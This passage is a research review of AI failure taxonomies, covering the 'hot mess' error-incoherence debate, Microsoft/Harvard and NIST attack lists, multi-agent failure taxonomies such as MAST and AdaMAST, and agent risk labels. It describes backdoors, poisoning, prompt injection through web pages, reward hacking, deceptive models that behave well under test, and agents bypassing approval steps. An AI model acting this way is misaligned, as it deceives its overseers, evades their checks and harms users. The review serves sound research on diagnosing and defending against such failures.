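Later studies have tested newer models but measured consistency differently, so they are not direct replications. Several found that errors often repeat. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching for documents. An error counted as consistent if the model took at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs. By this standard, 61% of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four, were consistent, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these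 errors were only differences in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Because so many errors repeated, taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. Three of the models then reached 87–88% accuracy, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but answered only 54–62% of the questions.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers to each question and looked at the questions where the majority was wrong. The wrong answers tended to cluster on a single option, more strongly in larger models and in those built for reasoning. Choosing questions with a wrong majority favours consistent errors, but it doesn't obviously explain why the clustering grew with model size. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow a winding path in an image and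 list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Agents' results still vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeated the same 50 tasks, the results varied on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Their measure counts repeated success and repeated failure as equally consistent, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Together, the later results don't support a general rule that more capable models make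 more random errors.

### From benchmark errors to accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. One reason they give is that a language model has to learn to act as an optimiser, which they think is hard. The other is that small random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them.

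Their argument makes an exception for bad training objectives. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective. The second, bias_spec, is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. These correspond roughly to the broad senses of inner and outer misalignment. Hägele and colleagues believe bias_spec was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate wherever the objective is poor, as the CoastRunners score was, because making a model more capable reduces the other errors but not bias_spec. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

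RobertM thinks the experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* provide almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. One of RobertM's complaints is that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent", and RobertM sees no reason to find that reassuring. The paper's author replies that this would be a better position to be in, since any unintended goal would be unlikely to persist between runs. The author also regrets parts of the original blog post, which the team has revised. A colleague conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers. The paper's conference abstract still uses "incoherence", while later versions use "error-incoherence".

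A more serious problem is that consistent errors don't always come from a goal. RobertM points out that the small synthetic networks had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had some other goal. The outdated help page also produces perfectly consistent errors in a system that may have learned nothing wrong. Scatter doesn't prove confusion either. The text predictor outputs "thirty days" 40% of the time because 40% of its web pages give that figure, so it has an error-incoherence of 0.6 even though it learned accurately. One commenter adds that choosing moves at random is the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

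The method is also limited because it requires a right answer. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that consistency on benchmark questions can't show whether a system stays in touch with reality in open-ended use. Kinne worries that a model could drift gradually in one direction while still passing its tests. Kinne has founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, but the objection holds regardless. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confidently measure open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

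The two sides disagree most directly about hidden objectives. RobertM says the paper assumes away deceptive systems. The author answers that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, and so would show up as bias. That is true if the researchers measure that outcome. But if the system behaves well during tests and waits for a better opportunity, its few test errors might be genuine mistakes that vary from run to run, and the system would look like a hot mess.

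The strongest defence of the paper came from another commenter on RobertM's post. Some researchers expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals do. Such a system should fail consistently, like the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level. If capable models make random errors instead, that is some evidence against this expectation. The commenter still considers the paper "extremely weak evidence" that highly capable systems will get confused more often than they scheme. This is reasonable because a benchmark question usually gives a model little chance to pursue a goal of its own.

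Even as a description of ordinary failures, variance is a broad category. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests three mechanisms that might lie behind it, each with its own test:

- **Lost context:** the agent read the important instruction early on, but it no longer affects the agent's decisions thousands of words later. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should prevent the failure.
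- **Missing information:** the agent could have discovered the danger by asking a question or opening a file, but didn't. Prompting it to look first should help.
- **Wrong values:** the agent had everything it needed and still chose badly. This is what remains if neither of the other interventions works.

The post predicts that lost context accounts for most of the scatter on long tasks, but reports no experiment. If the prediction is right, one agent could need a reminder and another more training, even though both have the same error-incoherence.

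## Attacks, accidents and engineering faults

Security teams and maintenance engineers can classify most failures without referring to a model's reward or learned goals. A security team asks whether someone caused the failure on purpose, because an attacker may come back. Engineers need to know what to repair, so they ask which step in building or running the system went wrong.

### The Microsoft and Harvard list

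Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard compiled their list of failure modes because practitioners could not keep up with the research. More than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared in two years, along with many more on failures without an attacker. Earlier taxonomies had treated attacks and accidents separately, but the group put both in one document. They tried an early version on teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments, then revised it. Software developers and lawyers often equated the new failures with familiar software attacks such as data theft, so the group stressed the differences in the final version.

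In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to subvert the system, for example to force a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. The list has eleven such failures.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get a desired response | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features through careful queries | No |
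| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds a model from its answers | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes a system do a task it was not built for | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Fools a system with a real object, such as special eyewear | No |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model that others download | Yes |
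| Backdoor | Hides behaviour in a model until a trigger sets it off | Yes |
| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary bug in supporting software | Yes |

The last column shows that seven of the eleven attacks require no special privileges. These attacks can be hard to tell from normal use because little except intention separates the attacker from an ordinary user. For example, researchers copied a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML in ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries, each of which any customer could have sent.

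Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one where a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". There are six entries:

- **Reward hacking:** a system exploits a flawed reward, as the CoastRunners boat did.
- **Side effects:** a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal, like a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to move a box.
- **Distributional shifts:** a system can't adapt to an environment that differs from the one where developers tested it. Two agents that had learned to avoid lava failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.
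- **Natural adversarial examples:** a model misreads inputs that nobody has tampered with, which researchers find by searching for its mistakes.
- **Common corruption:** fog, noise, tilting or a change in brightness confuses a model.
- **Incomplete testing:** developers don't test a system in realistic conditions. They may guard a car against doctored stop signs and forget that the wind can knock a sign down.

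The taxonomy groups reward hacking with foggy images because neither needs an attacker, but the two have little else in common. Its definition of unintentional failure, which requires a formally correct outcome, fits reward hacking well, because the boat's behavior was formally correct by the game's own scoring. But a classifier that misreads a stop sign in fog isn't correct in any sense, so the "unintentional" category is really just whatever failures aren't attacks.

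Some accidents closely resemble attacks. When noise in an X-ray makes a model classify a healthy patient as ill, the failure is a perturbation attack if someone added the noise to cause that error, and common corruption if a worn-out sensor produced it. An attacker can search for the most damaging noise, which makes the attack harder to defend against, but the model's weakness may be the same in both cases.

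"Intentional" refers only to the intent of attackers. If a model deliberately deceived its developers, the failure would count as unintentional, and the nearest entry would be reward hacking.

### Pai's objection

In December 2019 a member of a system safety mailing list shared the taxonomy with other engineers. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, replied that many of the entries seemed to be failures of machine learning components, while others were failures of the process used to develop those components and could cause the component failures. Pai asked whether people commonly combine the two.

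Incomplete testing is the clearest example of how the entries overlap. If developers test a car's sign reader only in sunshine and it later misreads a sign in fog, the failure fits two entries, because common corruption describes how the component failed and incomplete testing describes why nobody found the weakness earlier. Anyone counting incidents would have to count it twice or pick one entry arbitrarily. The attacks overlap too, because poisoning takes place during training but people notice it later as a wrong output, which could look just like the result of a perturbation.

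Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted their list to change how engineers work, which is a reasonable defence of including incomplete testing, since engineers can schedule a test in fog but can't reduce accidents as directly. The objection still holds for classification, because incomplete testing is a lapse in development rather than a failure of the component. Recording the two in separate columns would fix this without losing anything useful.

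### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It excludes accidents, including failures caused by design and implementation flaws without an attacker. It also excludes ordinary break-ins to the computers that run a model, which existing security taxonomies cover.

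They sort attacks along five dimensions:

- **System:** predictive, such as a classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot.
- **Stage:** training or deployment.
- **Goal:** to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, or extract private information. For generative systems there is a fourth goal, getting around restrictions on use.
- **Capabilities:** what the attacker controls, such as training data, model parameters or documents the model will read.
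- **Knowledge:** anything from complete knowledge of the system to little more than the ability to send it queries.

In a backdoor attack on a street sign classifier, an attacker adds a small sticker to some training images of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained model later classifies a real stop sign as a speed limit if it has the same sticker. The attacker aims to corrupt the output of a predictive system and must control both the training data and the later input, so a defender who secures either one can stop the attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need both kinds of control.

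A technique can be listed under more than one goal. Four of the index's 36 entries are prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions a developer gave a language model. It has one entry under each of the four goals because it can serve all of them.

This way of sorting can also reveal weaknesses that come from a choice of architecture. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. A web page that a chatbot reads for information can therefore contain text that the chatbot follows as a command. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the chatbot's reward or training data.

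A drawback of leaving out accidents, however, is that NIST's taxonomy can cover one failure and exclude another that produces the same wrong answer. If an intruder replaced the shop's current help page with February's, the wrong answer about the coat would result from an attack on a document the model reads, and the taxonomy would cover it. If an employee forgot to refresh the search index, the model would read the same old page and give the same answer, but the taxonomy would not cover the failure.

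### Bad data of unknown origin

The same difficulty is harder to resolve with training data. Suppose the shop finds the 400 wrong answers among its 5,000 fine-tuning examples, but the contractor has left and there are no records. The contractor may have been in a hurry, or a rival may have paid for the errors.

| Classification | Hurried contractor | Paid saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | No matching entry | Poisoning |
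| Vassilev and colleagues | Out of scope | Poisoning, by altered labels |
| Humbatova and colleagues | Wrong labels for training data | Wrong labels for training data |

The first row has an empty cell because none of the six unintentional entries covers accidentally corrupted training data. This is surprising, since developers told Humbatova and colleagues that wrong labels were common.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a feature that occurs there naturally. Inspecting the data may therefore not reveal whether a failure was an attack or an accident. For example, one clinic used a special scanner for patients it suspected of having cancer. A network that learned to answer "cancer" whenever it recognised that scanner would behave as if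 someone had planted a trigger, even though nobody had.

Khaddaj and colleagues can detect backdoors if they assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A detector built on that assumption would presumably also flag the scanner if that were the strongest feature, so it can find a suspicious pattern without showing that anyone put it there.

The motive behind a fault often doesn't affect the immediate repair. One defence that Vassilev and colleagues describe tests each training example and drops it if adding it makes the model less accurate. This can remove careless errors as well as planted ones.

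The motive matters more for what the shop does next. An attacker can choose the errors that do the most harm. In an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers added malicious samples to a medical dataset at a rate of 8%, the same as the share of bad answers in the shop's data. This changed the recommended dose of the anticoagulant warfarin by about 75% for half of the patients. An attacker can also adapt to whatever filter the shop installs. If the shop suspects sabotage, it has to review who can edit its data as well as correct the 400 answers.

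Sources can put even a well-documented case in different categories. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within hours it was repeating some users' racist and sexist remarks. Siva Kumar et al. and Vassilev et al. both class this as a poisoning attack. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, instead lists Tay on its web page *The Cult of AI* among systems that people left to work without human help before the systems were ready. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) does include a category for attacks, "AI Pwned", which covers cases where malicious actors fool an AI or get it to reveal protected information.

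Both labels are defensible, because some users set out to corrupt Tay and Microsoft chose to let it learn from strangers in real time. Vassilev and colleagues call the episode an attack but also treat it as a warning about models that keep learning from their users. When several people contribute to a failure, whether it counts as intentional depends on whose intentions one considers.

### Motive and timing together

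*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies dangerous AI by motive and timing. People may make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment may make it dangerous, or it may become dangerous independently by modifying itself. Each of these can happen before or after deployment, which gives a matrix of eight cells. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the computer's memory, for example, is an environmental cause after deployment. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many earlier lists of AI risks, used this matrix as the starting point for its classification of causes, partly because it was simple and comprehensive.

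The matrix has a place for both versions of the bad labels and for the outdated help page, which would be a mistake after deployment. But the "by mistake, before deployment" cell would contain the mislabelled answers, the star-rating reward and the bug in the TRL library, which each need a different repair. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most reported problems could fit several cells, and that problems may enter at both stages.

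### Ninety-two kinds of engineering fault

Humbatova and colleagues divided the engineering mistakes much more finely. They studied deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and built their categories from the bottom up because they thought the field was too young for a fixed set.

The researchers began with 564 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects all used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the three most popular toolkits for deep learning. The researchers collected bug reports and code changes from the most active projects, but 97 of a random sample of 100 had nothing to do with using the toolkits. They therefore kept only items containing at least one of 105 relevant words, such as "layer" or "epoch". They also collected questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help. In the 1,059 items they read from the two sites,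 they found 149 deep learning faults.

Two of the researchers then interviewed 20 developers, half academics and half practitioners, for an average of 37 minutes each. They opened with a general question about problems and bugs, then asked about subjects such as training data and model structure. The interviews added 226 instances, for a total of 375 instances of 92 types.

| Fault | Instances from GitHub and Stack Overflow | Instances from interviews |
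|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape (a grid of numbers with the wrong dimensions) | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong use of a toolkit's commands | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preparation of the training data | 11 | 22 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels for training data | 1 | 12 |

The interviews added 27 of the 92 types, and without them the list would have misrepresented the work. One interviewee called forum questions and real projects "two worlds, completely different worlds". A dimension mismatch often stops the program with an error message, which makes a good forum question, but a shortage of data produces a mediocre model without any error, and strangers on a forum can't supply more data.

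The types fall into five broad categories: the model, its inputs, its training, the use of graphics processors and the use of the toolkit's commands. Choices that the outer and inner labels tend to hide have their own entries here:

- **Architecture:** one team assumed that each half of its network needed at least four layers. It ended up with half as many and got better results.
- **Data:** classes may be unbalanced, labels wrong or examples too few.
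- **Testing:** developers may choose a poor measure of performance or divide the data badly between training and testing. If the shop put near-copies of the same customer question in both parts, its chatbot could pass the test from memory.

A network with too many layers is badly built, even if its objective and goal are right. An engineer can fix it by removing some layers.

Humbatova and colleagues checked their taxonomy by surveying 21 other developers. For 13 of the 15 categories in the survey, at least half of the respondents had encountered the fault. The most common was problems with training data, which 95% had encountered, and 78% of those said the problems took a lot of effort to fix. The least common was a missing, redundant or wrong layer, at 24%. Some respondents suggested faults they thought were missing from the taxonomy. The researchers judged that three were ordinary coding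 problems, three fit existing categories, and one described an effect instead of a cause. The survey was small, and 13 of the respondents were the researchers' personal contacts, so it is stronger evidence that the categories are real than that the list is complete.

### Causes that outsiders have to guess

Humbatova and colleagues could read the code and question the people who wrote it. Someone studying a public incident usually has only news reports. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed a scheme for working with so little information. It records three things about each incident in the AI Incident Database:

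- **Goal:** what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. Reports nearly always reveal this.
- **Method:** how the system works, for example with a transformer network. Outsiders can often find out or infer this.
- **Failure cause:** the technical reason for the failure, such as a bias in the data. This usually takes expert judgment.

The annotator works from the most certain item to the least. For a mistranslation, they take the system's goal from the incident report. They then infer the likely method and causes from the methods used by systems in earlier translation incidents and from experts' knowledge of how translation systems work and fail. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential", links it to a passage in the report and explains the reasoning. Annotators can also add new labels.

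Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents when they published, about 12% of the database. On average, each incident was labelled with 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Slightly more than half of the labels were marked only as "potential".

With enough incidents, a developer could look up which causes tend to accompany a particular architecture before using it. But if the first annotators guess wrongly about why translation systems fail, later annotators may see that guess on similar incidents and repeat it until it looks like a pattern. The "potential" label protects against this only if people who count the causes separate guesses from facts.

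An annotator who had only the transcript about the coat could record customer service as the goal and a language model as the likely method. The annotator could then list bad labels, a flawed reward and an outdated page as potential causes.

### Systems that could never have worked

All of these schemes assume that someone could have built a system to do the job. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) drops this assumption. It argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers often debate whether a system is ethical before anyone has checked whether it works. Its taxonomy, based on 283 cases, has four classes.

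| Class | Subclasses |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible |
| Engineering failures | Design failures; implementation failures; missing safety features |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues; failure under adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities |

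A task is conceptually impossible when its premise is false. MITRE's *Five AI Fails* gives examples that fit, such as products that claim to detect criminal tendencies or measure intelligence from a photograph of someone's face. More photographs would not help, because the face doesn't contain the information. A practically impossible task might make sense, but the developers lack something essential, such as data. For example, the shop might want to predict which new customers will return their coats but have records of only twelve orders.

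In this class, the mistake comes before any choice of architecture, data or testing. A developer could train a face-reading product on carefully entered labels, with faultless code and no attacker, and even get a good score on a test set with the same biases as the training set. Humbatova and colleagues' list would offer little help, since the right repair is to abandon the product. The labels "outer" and "inner" don't help much either, because using them assumes that a better objective or better training would produce a system that works.

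Attacks are one of the ten subclasses in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, compared with eleven of the seventeen entries in the Microsoft and Harvard list. Neither figure measures how often attacks happen. The Microsoft and Harvard list drew largely on research papers, where attacks are a popular subject, while *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* started from cases of deployed systems.

A failure in one class can also cause a failure in another. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reuses the taxonomy for general-purpose AI, says that many engineering, post-deployment and communication failures may result from misunderstanding what a model can do. A salesperson's exaggeration might lead a hospital to use a system for a task the system can't perform, and it might then fail on unusual patients. Pai's objection applies again, because the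 taxonomy puts the exaggeration and the failure it causes in separate classes.

### Long lists, old lists and unexplained behaviour

Finer lists take more work to build and use. Two annotators each spent about 555 hours classifying 555 faults in attention-based networks for *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Attention is the mechanism that transformers and some other networks use to weight each part of an input.

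Their results also show how quickly such taxonomies become outdated. Only 27.6% of the faults fitted Humbatova and colleagues' deep learning categories. Another 20.4% were ordinary programming errors, and 52% fitted no existing taxonomy. Jahan and colleagues added seven categories for these. The largest covers mistakes in masking, which hides parts of the input from the attention mechanism. They then checked 384 faults from older kinds of network and found none that belonged in the new categories.

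The figure of 52% probably overstates the problem, because the cases came from searches for words such as "attention" and "transformer". Such searches favour faults specific to attention over the everyday errors that developers of the same networks also make. Even so, the older list clearly had no suitable category for many faults in the kind of network that now dominates the field.

An old category can also fit a fault without being useful. In one of Jahan and colleagues' examples, a language model stored earlier results to save time but failed to update the positions of new words. It produced wrong output with no error message. Under Humbatova and colleagues' scheme this is a "model" fault, and under another scheme it is a "logic error". Both labels are accurate, but neither would help a programmer trace the fault to the stored results.

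Lists of attacks also go out of date. Siva Kumar and colleagues called theirs a "living document" and expected to add to it. It doesn't mention prompt injection, which now appears throughout NIST's index for generative systems, though an analyst might stretch perturbation or reprogramming to include it. NIST also intends to update its taxonomy, and doesn't try to cover the whole literature, which had grown by more than 11,354 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Unlike "conceptually impossible", the label "practically impossible" can also become outdated, because a task that lacked data or a capable enough model in 2022 may be feasible now.

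Updating a list of faults won't make it explain how a model behaves. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about loading images with their colour channels in the wrong order, and said of the program, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did". The fault is easy to name and correct, but its name doesn't explain what the network did with the images. Engineers also often identify a wrong layer or an unsuitable structure only because changing it improved the results. The label is then a good guide to repair because it records what worked, but it doesn't explain why the original network performed badly.

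Jahan and colleagues went further than most by testing which root causes tend to produce which symptoms. The four diagnostic rules they derived account for 33% of the attention-specific faults.

Classifying a failure by its source explains least when a model generalises in an unexpected way. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o misbehave on subjects other than code. An engineer could file that code under "low quality of training data", or under poisoning if someone had planted it. Either label identifies the examples to remove, but neither explains why the misbehaviour spread.

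## Failures of systems built from several parts

A label such as "low quality of training data" implies that someone built the model badly. But by the time customers use a model, it is usually one part of a larger system. A language model on its own only continues text. Developers turn it into an agent that can look up an order or send a refund by adding a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, permissions and software through which the model acts. They may also give it a memory or have several agents share the work.

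Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists fifteen ways in which such systems fail. Five of them might affect the shop's support system like this:

| Part | Job in the shop | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gives the model its instructions | One line asks for short answers and another for full details |
| Memory | Supplies the earlier messages | It drops the message saying that the coat was in the sale |
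| Tools | Search the help site and send refunds | The payment company changes its data format, and refund requests fail |
| Other agents | Draft and check answers | Two agents lose their shared notes and work on different versions of the order |
| Serving software | Passes requests to a model | It saves money by sending some questions to a weaker model |

All of these failures can happen without any change to the model's training objective, and an engineer could fix each one without any training. Better training might still help, since a more careful model could notice the missing message and ask about it.

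Vinay groups fifteen failures by whether they arise inside the model, in its input or in the software that uses its output, and concludes that all of them are system failures rather than model failures. That conclusion is too strong for failures inside the model, such as hallucinations, which predictive training can produce without any surrounding software.

### MAST and its fourteen failure modes

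Teams of agents often do little better than a single agent. To find out why, Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven popular frameworks for building such teams, on more than 200 tasks (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). With the help of six expert annotators, they built their categories from traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups.

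| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or wrongly |

"Misalignment" here means poor coordination between agents and has nothing to do with training objectives.

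Suppose the shop uses three agents. A customer tells the first agent that she bought her coat in the sale. That agent asks the second only how long people have to return a coat, and the second looks up the rule for full-price goods. The third approves "thirty days" without checking whether the coat was a sale item. In MAST's terms, the first agent withheld information, the second didn't ask for clarification and the third verified the answer incompletely. Any one of them could have prevented the mistake, so the labels don't identify a single cause. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to failed runs, accordingly treats the labels as descriptions of the failures rather than explanations.

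Some failures fit MAST poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on a midpoint while trying to agree on a probability, and reports that no MAST entry clearly matches this behavior.

### Why 94% agreement becomes 0.77

Three annotators labelled 15 of the traces to test whether people could apply MAST consistently. Their agreement, corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, was 0.88 out of 1. Cemri and colleagues also had a language model label traces, and it matched the experts on 94% of judgements, but its kappa was only 0.77.

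The two figures differ because most failure modes are absent from most traces, which makes "absent" an easy guess. In this invented example, a person and a model each make 100 judgements about whether a failure mode is present:

| | Model says present | Model says absent |
|---|---|---|
| Person says present | 12 | 3 |
| Person says absent | 3 | 82 |

They match on 94 judgements. Each says "present" 15 times, so chance alone would give 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and

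κ = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.76.

A useless judge that always said "absent" would match the person 85% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Agreement was lower in two later studies that asked for a main cause or culprit. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators each chose a primary category from four based on MAST, and scored 0.62 on a version of kappa for several raters. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators named the agent mainly responsible for a failure and the step where it began. Before any discussion, they scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic. The studies used different traces and statistics, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with MAST's 0.88. But naming a main cause or culprit may be harder, because two people could agree that all three agents in the coat example made mistakes and still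 disagree about which mistake mattered most.

### AdaMAST writes a list for each system

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, places MAST among taxonomies that sort failures by where the collaboration breaks down. Several of MAST's creators have since proposed sorting failures by where someone would fix them. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) present AdaMAST, a procedure in which language models write a separate taxonomy for each system from its traces. They argue that a list written in advance can't cover the failures of a role that doesn't exist yet, or every mistake that a physics or programming agent might make.

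Only the three top-level categories are the same for every system:

| Category | Where the repair goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The orchestration, meaning the software that runs and coordinates the agents | A run ends before the task is complete |
| Role | One agent's job or its connections to others | A coordinator combines conflicting answers badly |
| Domain | The system's knowledge of the task | A calculation breaks a physical law |

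AdaMAST produces role categories only for systems with separate roles. It produced 13 for a programming system with several specialised agents and none for a simple maths system.

A failure's category can still depend on which repair an engineer prefers. To prevent the wrong answer about the coat, the shop could tell its first agent to pass on every detail (a role repair), make the software forward the whole conversation (a system repair), or teach the search agent that sale goods have their own rule (a domain repair).

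AdaMAST begins by having a language model study the traces, propose categories and remove duplicates. Four models then independently label five traces that were not used to write the list. AdaMAST accepts the list if the models' average kappa is at least 0.75 for broad areas of failure and the categories cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues point out that passing shows that models can apply the list consistently, not that its categories are correct.

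### What the tailored lists improved

Cemri and colleagues tested whether the lists help improve agents. In one set of experiments, a program repeatedly rewrote an agent system's code using feedback on earlier failures. The feedback was either a free-text critique or a diagnosis that used AdaMAST's categories and quoted evidence from the traces.

| Test | Problems | Free-text critique | AdaMAST |
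|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 655 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 40 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (maths) | 30 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about text) | 30 | 88.2% | 91.7% |

AdaMAST did better on all five, but the first two results come from single runs and the others from small sets of problems. The researchers tested MAST's fixed list only on OlympiadBench, where it reached 89.5%. Named categories therefore helped even without tailoring, and tailoring added another 2.4 points.

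The researchers also had agents pause during programming tasks to check their own work. GPT-5, running in the SWE-agent harness, solved 25 of 50 tasks without these checks, 30 with free-text reflection, 34 with MAST's fixed list and 35 with AdaMAST's tailored one. In the Claude Code harness, with a smaller Claude model and three repetitions, the success rates were 64.0% without a list, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with AdaMAST.

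A third use of AdaMAST's categories was choosing the best of five finished attempts at a task. Across three harnesses, this raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points over a single attempt, and by 1 to 4.5 points over MAST. However, a list written for olympiad maths did at least as well on these computer tasks as the list written for them, scoring 74.2% against 73.0% in one harness. The gain over a single attempt therefore doesn't show that the categories have to match the system. Cemri and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the software that turns the categories into a choice.

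The lists differed greatly between systems, although the systems had many of the same general problems. The researchers measured overlap as the number of categories two lists shared, divided by the number of distinct categories across the two lists. The average overlap between lists for six kinds of task was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 categories would have if they shared five (5/35). When they mapped the lists onto broad families such as looping and format errors, the overlap rose to 0.50.

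Successful runs contain failures too. In one harness, on tasks with mixed results, the median successful attempt showed three of AdaMAST's failure modes and the median unsuccessful one showed four. In another experiment, models predicted whether a run had succeeded. On maths problems, they did worse if they first had to check each category in the list, because they treated every fault they found as a sign that the run had failed. An agent may make a mistake and recover, much as a fault in ordinary software may never cause a failure.

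### Loud and silent faults

If the software around the agents alters a message, a trace of what the agents wrote may not show it. *FailureAtlas*, by Pandey and Singh of the company Metriqual, sorts faults in this software by layer and by whether ordinary monitoring would detect them. Loud faults cause a crash or an error message, while silent faults produce wrong content even though the server reports success.

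| Layer | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A routine health check holds up all other requests | |
| Streaming | | Separate tool requests merge into one |
| Conversation state | | Simultaneous conversations overwrite each other |
| Model behaviour | | |
| Costs and limits | Programs all retry at once; a counter never goes back down | |

Pandey and Singh found the overwritten conversations in their own test software. When the software switched to a backup model with five conversations running at once, it preserved their content almost perfectly. With 100 at once, the preservation rate fell to about 28%, because the backup model was receiving fragments of other conversations. The server reported success for every request. If this happened at the shop, the chatbot might answer about somebody else's full-price coat, and anyone reading the answer would probably blame the model.

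Whether a fault is silent depends on what the company monitors and when. The merged tool requests, for example, cause no error until the next turn of the conversation. The column is still useful because it shows a team the gaps in its monitoring, which neither MAST nor AdaMAST records.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but they base this on only two silent cases in a catalogue of five entries. They included only faults with a documented source and a fully explained mechanism, and found none that belonged under model behaviour. That category is empty because the entry rules were strict, so it isn't evidence that models rarely cause failures.

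### Source, failure and harm

A failure's layer and visibility don't indicate how much damage it did. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives each unsafe trace three labels: the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the real-world harm. If a malicious file in a code repository led an agent to run a dangerous command that leaked passwords, the file would be the source, running the command would be the failure and the leak would be the harm. With a single list of labels, an annotator would have to choose one of the three.

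The same division covers the shop's February help page, which didn't fit any of the four training signals. The source is bad information from a tool, the failure is that the agent didn't check it, and the harm is financial. However, each trace gets only one main label per dimension, so with the three careless agents, an annotator would have to pick one of their mistakes.

Many of the labels describe actions visible in a trace, such as bypassing an approval step or sending a message to the wrong channel. Two people can agree that an agent skipped an approval without deciding whether it wanted to escape oversight. This makes such labels much more practical than asking what goal a system has learned.

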